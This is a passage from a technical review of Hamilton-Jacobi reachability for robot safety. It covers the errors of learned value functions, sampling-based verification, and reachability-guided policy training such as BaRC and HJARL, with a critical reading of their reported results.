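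A learned value function with a small residual can still classify an unsafe state as safe. For the earlier braking car, the true value is $x - v^2/8$. If a network learns $x - v^2/8.2$ instead, its residual at 10 m/s is only about 0.24 metres per second. But at that speed, 12.3 m from the wall, the learned value is +0.1 and the true value is −0.2. In the worst case, a car that starts braking there hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

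According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact value function only in the limit where the residual vanishes over the whole domain. Training never gets the residual to exactly zero and measures it only at sampled points, so this convergence result guarantees little about any particular network. *ConDR* therefore calls for protection against false negatives, which are unsafe states that the network labels as safe.

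### Checking a network by sampling

A simulator can test a learned value function. If the value at a state is positive, a robot that starts there and follows the learned safety controller should not fail. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, used this test to correct the network after training. Chen was not involved in this work either.

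Let $\delta$ be the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. Every state with a value above $\delta$ is then safe, by definition. Finding $\delta$ exactly is too hard, so the method estimates it. It simulates $N$ random starting states, raises the threshold to the highest value among those that failed, and draws $N$ new states from above the threshold. It stops when a whole round has no failures. The theorem says that if

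$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big)$$

and the procedure stops in this way, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe.

Lin and Bansal chose $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which requires $2000 \times (\ln 10^{16} + 1)$, or 75,683, simulations per round. Raising the confidence adds few simulations because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm, but a ten times smaller $\epsilon$ needs ten times as many. For a steered car that had to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m, the procedure stopped after four rounds with a threshold of 0.37 m. The car must therefore treat any state with a learned margin below 0.37 m as unsafe, and that distance is larger than the obstacle's radius. Lin and Bansal had deliberately cut the network's training short, and a better network would need a smaller correction.

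This guarantee is probabilistic, and it assumes a lot. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the states the guarantee covers, and the simulator must match the robot. Most importantly, the theorem is for a model with no disturbance, whereas the original guarantee was so strong because it held against an adversarial one. Adding the disturbance back is hard because a simulation can apply the one that the network's gradient picks out as worst, but staying safe under that disturbance doesn't prove that the robot would stay safe under others.

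The guarantee also limits the fraction of states in the set that are unsafe, but not how often the robot reaches them. A safety filter leaves the policy alone until the value gets close to the threshold, so a policy that steers toward danger repeatedly brings the robot to the edge of the safe set. If the unsafe 0.1% of states all lie in a layer at the edge that makes up 1% of the set, the theorem still holds, but a tenth of the states where the filter intervenes are unsafe.

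A single badly learned region can push the threshold up and throw away a lot of good space. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If $k$ of $N$ samples from a fixed set fail, then at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\beta$, for any $\epsilon$ that satisfies

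$$\Pr\big[K_\epsilon \le k\big] \le \beta$$

Here $K_\epsilon$ is the number of failures in $N$ independent simulations that each fail with probability $\epsilon$, so the left side is the binomial probability of $k$ or fewer failures. For $k = 0$ it is $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Lin and Bansal derived the condition first from scenario optimisation, which draws conclusions about an optimisation problem from random samples of its constraints, and then from conformal prediction, a standard way of measuring the uncertainty of machine-learning models. In a problem with three cars and nine variables, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, so, with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

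Tolerating failures can be worthwhile. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the usable share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81. But the check can't make up for a bad network. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the learned safe set reached the 99.99% level. Lin and Bansal recovered a share of 0.19 only after retraining the network on the simulated outcomes. They leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

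An engineer who needs to check every state can use optimisation instead of sampling. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes a learned safety filter whose network can be written as a set of constraints, so a solver can search for violations of the safety conditions. If the solver proves that there are none, the conditions hold at every state. Such searches tend to slow down as networks grow, so they suit small networks best.

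Neural networks have since been applied to systems with far more than nine or ten variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, where a grid with only two points per dimension would need about $10^{24}$ points. The same method also worked for small race cars with more than 16,000 sensor inputs. Lin and Bansal's formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so 75,683 simulations per round would also be enough for an 80-dimensional network, but the guarantee would still hold only without wind.

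## What does reachability add when it is used to train a policy?

A filter doesn't change the policy behind it, so if the policy keeps steering toward walls, the filter has to stop it every time. Reachability can also be used during training, so that the policy steers toward walls less often. *Generating Robust Supervision for Learning-Based Visual Navigation Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), a study from Chen's group, contrasts its approach of building the disturbance into the training data with methods like the safety framework of Fisac and others, which wrap a safety controller around the policy. Researchers still use both approaches. For example, in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu (2025) let a real robot learn behind a filter that becomes more cautious where its model is wrong.

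In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) gave two reasons for addressing safety during training. A safety filter is hard to build for a robot that sees only through a camera, because the robot lacks full information about its state. A filter also can't make a bad policy good at its task. They also found that training for safety and using a filter work well together.

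Without a filter to check the network's actions, training alone does not prove that a policy is safe, so the evidence for these methods consists of success rates and collision counts. The same is true when the filter itself is learned. For example, Asayesh Ghalehseyf (2023), in *Addressing Multi-Objective and domain adaptation Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis with Chen on the committee, used reachability values to reward a network that interrupts robots' ordinary controllers to prevent collisions.

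### Learning faster

Chen's early papers on training with reachability aimed at data efficiency, not safety. *BaRC* (Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues, 2018), which Chen co-wrote, dealt with robots that earn a reward only when they reach a goal. An untrained robot acting at random almost never gets there, so it has almost no reward to learn from.

BaRC starts training from states next to the goal. Once the policy succeeds from more than half of the starting states, a reachability program uses a simplified model to work out where the robot could have been 0.1 seconds earlier, and training continues from those states. The starting states spread backwards until they include the real starting state. These reachable sets contain the states from which at least one control leads to the goal, with no disturbance, so the robot should be inside them, unlike the tube around an obstacle, which it should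 avoid.

On a simulated car with five state variables, BaRC succeeded from more than 95% of 100 test positions within 30 rounds of training in all five runs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard learning algorithm that BaRC builds on, succeeded from almost none by itself. On a simulated quadrotor, PPO alone learned to hover in place to avoid crashing. With BaRC, it learned to reach the goal every time within four to eight rounds, although each round took two to three times as long.

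Ivanovic and colleagues used the reachable sets to guide the search, not to verify safety, so they could accept rough approximations. Large model errors could invalidate a safety proof, but here they could only make training worse. The researchers split the car's model into pieces with one or two variables each, and BaRC still beat the alternatives when the simulated car's steering responded 50% more strongly than the model predicted.

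Lyu and Chen's *TTR-Based Reward for Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Model Priors* (2019) puts reachability into the reward instead. They computed the *time to reach*, the shortest time in which a nominal model could get to the goal from each state, and subtracted it from the reward at every step. Unlike straight-line distance, the time to reach is longer when a car close to the goal faces the wrong way. The nominal car model had only three state variables, and computing its time to reach took 5 seconds. The policy also received the car's speed, its turn rate and eight laser readings. On a quadrotor task, the policy succeeded more than 90% of the time after about 90,000 steps with each of three learning algorithms.

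This scheme gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal and −400 for a collision. That discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. If either event ends the run, a 5% risk of crashing lowers the expected reward by at most 70 points, which is 5% of the 1,400-point difference between the two. A detour that adds 15 steps, all spent five seconds from the goal, lowers it by 75. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a policy that maximises this reward would risk the crash rather than take the detour.

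In *MBB*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) followed this with a method that uses a simple model's value function as the learning algorithm's first estimate of how well each state will turn out. The method leaves the reward unchanged and, like the earlier one, aims to learn from less data.

### Training for the network's own mistakes

Reachability is a safety method because it accounts for disturbance, but BaRC's curriculum and the time-to-reach reward leave disturbance out. The visual navigation study, also from 2019, includes it.

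Li and colleagues started from an existing system that uses one camera to steer a robot through an unfamiliar building. A neural network receives the image and outputs a *waypoint*, a nearby position and heading. A conventional planner computes a smooth path to the waypoint, a controller follows the path briefly, and the network receives a new image. Sometimes the network puts the waypoint slightly in the wrong place, which rarely matters in an open room but can make the robot hit the frame of a doorway.

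The researchers treated these errors like wind. In their model, the robot has four state variables: two for position, plus speed and heading. The disturbance can push it in any direction at up to 0.05 m/s and turn it at up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) per second. Using a map of the building, they computed two value functions. $V_R$ is the least time the robot needs to reach the goal without hitting anything, and $V_C$ is the longest it can put off a collision, both under the worst disturbance. The two combine into a cost for each state:

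$$J = V_R + \alpha\,(\bar V_C - V_C)$$

Here $\bar V_C$ is the largest time to collision that the computation allows. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30, so being one second closer to a possible collision carries the same penalty as a 30-second delay.

An automated expert then drove a simulated robot through scans of two real buildings. Every 1.5 seconds, it considered a grid of waypoints, discarded those that would require the robot to exceed its speed or turning limits, and chose the one whose path had the lowest cost. The researchers stored each choice with the camera image and the robot's speed and turn rate, which gave them 150,000 training examples. Unlike the expert, the trained network had no map.

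Because the disturbance makes it costly to pass close to a wall, the expert drives through the middle of doorways. The older system's expert used a heuristic cost based on the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle. Li and colleagues compared the resulting networks on 200 simulated tasks in a third building:

| Network's output | Expert | Success | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
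| Waypoint | Reachability | 63.8% | 21.0 s |
| Waypoint | Heuristic | 52.3% | 18.8 s |
| Waypoint | Reachability without disturbance | 49.2% | 16.2 s |
| Control commands | Reachability | 8.0% | 19.6 s |
| Control commands | Heuristic | 31.7% | 25.6 s |

The first and third rows differ only in the disturbance. Without it, the robot arrived almost five seconds sooner on average but succeeded less often, even slightly less often than with the heuristic. Li and colleagues call such paths "too optimal" because they pass so close to obstacles that a small error causes a collision. The time-to-reach and time-to-collision functions gave no advantage without the disturbance, so the improvement seems to come from planning for errors.

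The 11.6-percentage-point lead over the heuristic is a little more than two standard errors, so it is probably not just luck in the choice of tasks. The lead was largest on hard tasks, where the path passed within 20 cm of an obstacle.

The last two rows are for end-to-end networks, which output acceleration and turn rate without a planner. These networks did much worse when trained to imitate the reachability expert than when trained to imitate the heuristic one. Li and colleagues explain that the reachability expert's control commands are more nuanced and so harder to learn.

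They also ran the networks on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, in three parts of SFU that were not in the training data. The waypoint network trained by the reachability expert reached the goal in all three. The waypoint network trained by the heuristic expert hit a wall at full speed each time, and neither end-to-end network reached the goal. All three routes led through narrow spaces and doorways, where the heuristic network had already done badly, so the tests don't show how the two waypoint networks would compare in an average building.

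Li and colleagues did not show that the network's errors stay within the assumed limits. They chose the limits by experiment and left a more principled choice to future work. At the top speed of 0.6 m/s, the worst disturbance within those limits would push an uncorrected robot about 18 cm off its line in 1.5 seconds. The network can easily exceed that if it puts a waypoint half a metre to the wrong side of a door frame. Li and colleagues found that it chose poor waypoints when a room's layout differed too much from those in training.

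Even a verified limit would not have made the trained network safe in every case. The expert used the value functions only to choose between waypoints, and the network learned to imitate those choices by reducing its average squared error. That average can be low even when a few errors are large, so it does not guarantee that no error will lead to a collision.

Li included the study in a 2020 master's thesis, *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, which Chen supervised. Bansal, who co-wrote the study, later pursued a related idea with Qiu and Ciftci. They push the expert towards obstacles while it demonstrates a task and record how it recovers, so the network trains on more dangerous situations and the right response to each. An earlier version, SafeGIL, computed these pushes with HJ reachability and could not handle more than five or six state variables.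 Qiu and colleagues instead estimate the worst push by simulating many random control sequences.

This worked for a simulated four-legged robot whose policy receives 92 inputs. With 80 demonstrations, the policy collided in about 25% of test runs, which is fewer than with ordinary imitation but still far too many for a robot with no other protection. The estimated pushes also only approximate the worst ones. Qiu and colleagues compared them with pushes from a reachability computation on a three-variable car and found a mean squared difference of 0.19. Each push is either +0.5 or −0.5 radians per second, so if the figure is in those units, the two methods gave opposite pushes in about a fifth of the states.

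### A worst-case opponent

A policy can also be trained against an opponent. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the opponent is a second network that learns to disturb the robot. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* that such opponents can be hard to interpret and may produce implausible disturbances. Their method, HJARL, developed in Chen's group, replaces the second network with a reachability computation.

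Before training, the program solves the reachability equation $N$ times, each time with a higher limit on the disturbance, and stores the value functions $V^1,\dots,V^N$. At the start of each training episode, it draws one of them at random, with a distribution that gradually favours stronger disturbances. At every step, it then applies the disturbance

$$d_t = \arg\max_{d}\ \nabla V^i(x_t)\cdot f^i(x_t,u_t,d)$$

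where $x_t$ is the state of the nominal model, $u_t$ is the policy's action and $f^i$ is the model with the $i$-th disturbance limit. In this convention, low values are good for the controller, so the disturbance pushes the value up as fast as it can. PPO updates the policy from the recorded episodes, and the process repeats until the policy converges.

An engineer can see how strong this opponent is and why it pushes in a particular direction. But another opponent might hurt the policy more, because the value function assumes that the robot will respond optimally, which a half-trained policy doesn't do. In the quadrotor model that Hu and colleagues used, the disturbance adds to the control, so its direction doesn't depend on the policy's action. A learned opponent can at least search for the current policy's weaknesses.

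A quadrotor has 12 state variables, twice as many as a grid can handle. The nominal model keeps six of them, the three orientation angles and the three rotation rates. It leaves out position and velocity, although the policy loses reward for being far from its destination. Hu and colleagues used 21 disturbance limits, from zero to twice the strongest torque the controller can apply. In the upper half of that range, the disturbance can overpower the controller, so no policy could guarantee stability.

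After 10 million training steps, they measured how long each policy kept the quadrotor flying, up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 30 episodes. PPO trained without an opponent, while RAP trained against several learned opponents.

| Method | Reachability disturbance | Random disturbance | Constant disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJARL | 702 ± 454 | 901 ± 295 | 677 ± 457 |
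| PPO | 287 ± 430 | 968 ± 171 | 638 ± 474 |
| RARL | 253 ± 408 | 738 ± 433 | 313 ± 449 |
| RAP | 257 ± 411 | 802 ± 394 | 675 ± 458 |

The standard deviation of the episode lengths is close to the maximum possible. For lengths between 0 and 1,000 steps with a mean of 702, that maximum is about 457, reached only if every episode lasts either 0 or 1,000 steps. So HJARL kept the quadrotor flying to the end in roughly seven episodes out of ten, and in the others the quadrotor crashed almost at once.

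HJARL's lead in the first column is probably too large to be chance, but that test drew its disturbances from the stored value functions that HJARL, unlike the other methods, had trained on. The other two columns are a fairer comparison, and HJARL has no clear advantage in them. Plain PPO lasted longer under random disturbances, and HJARL and RAP were practically tied under constant ones. With 30 episodes, the standard error of a mean is as much as 87 steps, so neither result shows which of the leading methods is better. Hu and colleagues also describe HJARL's performance as comparable to that of other methods.

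### Seven games from winning positions

Hu and colleagues also trained policies to control the defender in a pursuit game, where the defender tries to catch an attacker before it reaches a target area. The attacker's moves came from reachability analysis. In a simulation with two moving points, the joint state has only four variables, so they could solve the whole game on a grid and compare the solution with the learned policy.

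PPO trains a second network, called the *critic*, to estimate how much reward the policy will collect from each state. HJARL's critic gave low values to mostly the same starting positions from which the attacker can force a win, according to the grid solution. The critics of RARL and RAP matched the grid solution less well, which Hu and colleagues attribute to opponents that keep changing during training. They suggest using HJARL's critic to roughly approximate the region where the attacker wins and to check whether training has converged. Their evidence is heat maps for two defender positions, and they did not measure the error. A critic estimates expected reward, so a high value doesn't prove that the defender will win.

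The researchers then played the game with two small TurtleBot3 robots in an arena two metres square. HJARL's defender caught an automatic attacker in 6 of 7 games, compared with 4 for RARL and 5 for RAP. When a person drove the attacker, HJARL's defender won 4 of 7 games, compared with 2 for RARL and 3 for RAP.

Seven games each are too few to rank the methods. Together, HJARL and RARL caught the automatic attacker in 10 of 14 games. If they were equally good, their shares of those 10 captures would still differ by two or more 56% of the time by chance.

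The losses matter more than the ranking because all seven games began from positions where reachability guarantees that an optimal defender wins, whatever the attacker does. HJARL's defender still lost one game to the automatic attacker and three to the person, so the guarantee did not carry over to the learned policy. Hu and colleagues report no games with the optimal defender for comparison, and differences between the robots and the model may have caused some of the losses. The guarantee would not have covered those games even with an optimal defender, because it assumes a correct model.

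The automatic attacker was also weaker than a worst-case attacker. For two robots that have to steer, the joint value function has six variables and takes up about 120 GB across all time steps, which was impractical. Hu and colleagues instead gave the attacker a three-variable value function for a game with no defender. This attacker headed for the target without taking the defender into account, but it still won once.

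Guarantees don't carry over partly because reinforcement learning and reachability optimise different things. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward over a chosen distribution of states, while reachability seeks every state from which the system can stay safe. A policy that fails from a rare 1% of starting states may lose only about 1% of its average reward, so training may do little to correct these failures. The paper's method therefore identifies during training which starting conditions a policy can handle safely, and trains the policy on those. On difficult starting conditions, the resulting policies achieved over 50% more coverage than the best existing method.

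Other researchers use reachability after training. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, use it to verify the finished policy. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to learn the value of the safety game, then uses that value to constrain the robot's actions.

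Hu and colleagues also suggest using learned value functions to extend HJARL to systems too large for a grid. Errors in a learned value function would carry over to any opponent based on it. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, for instance, limits each control to its extreme settings, such as full braking or none, so it does not converge to the exact optimal solution for systems that act in discrete time steps.
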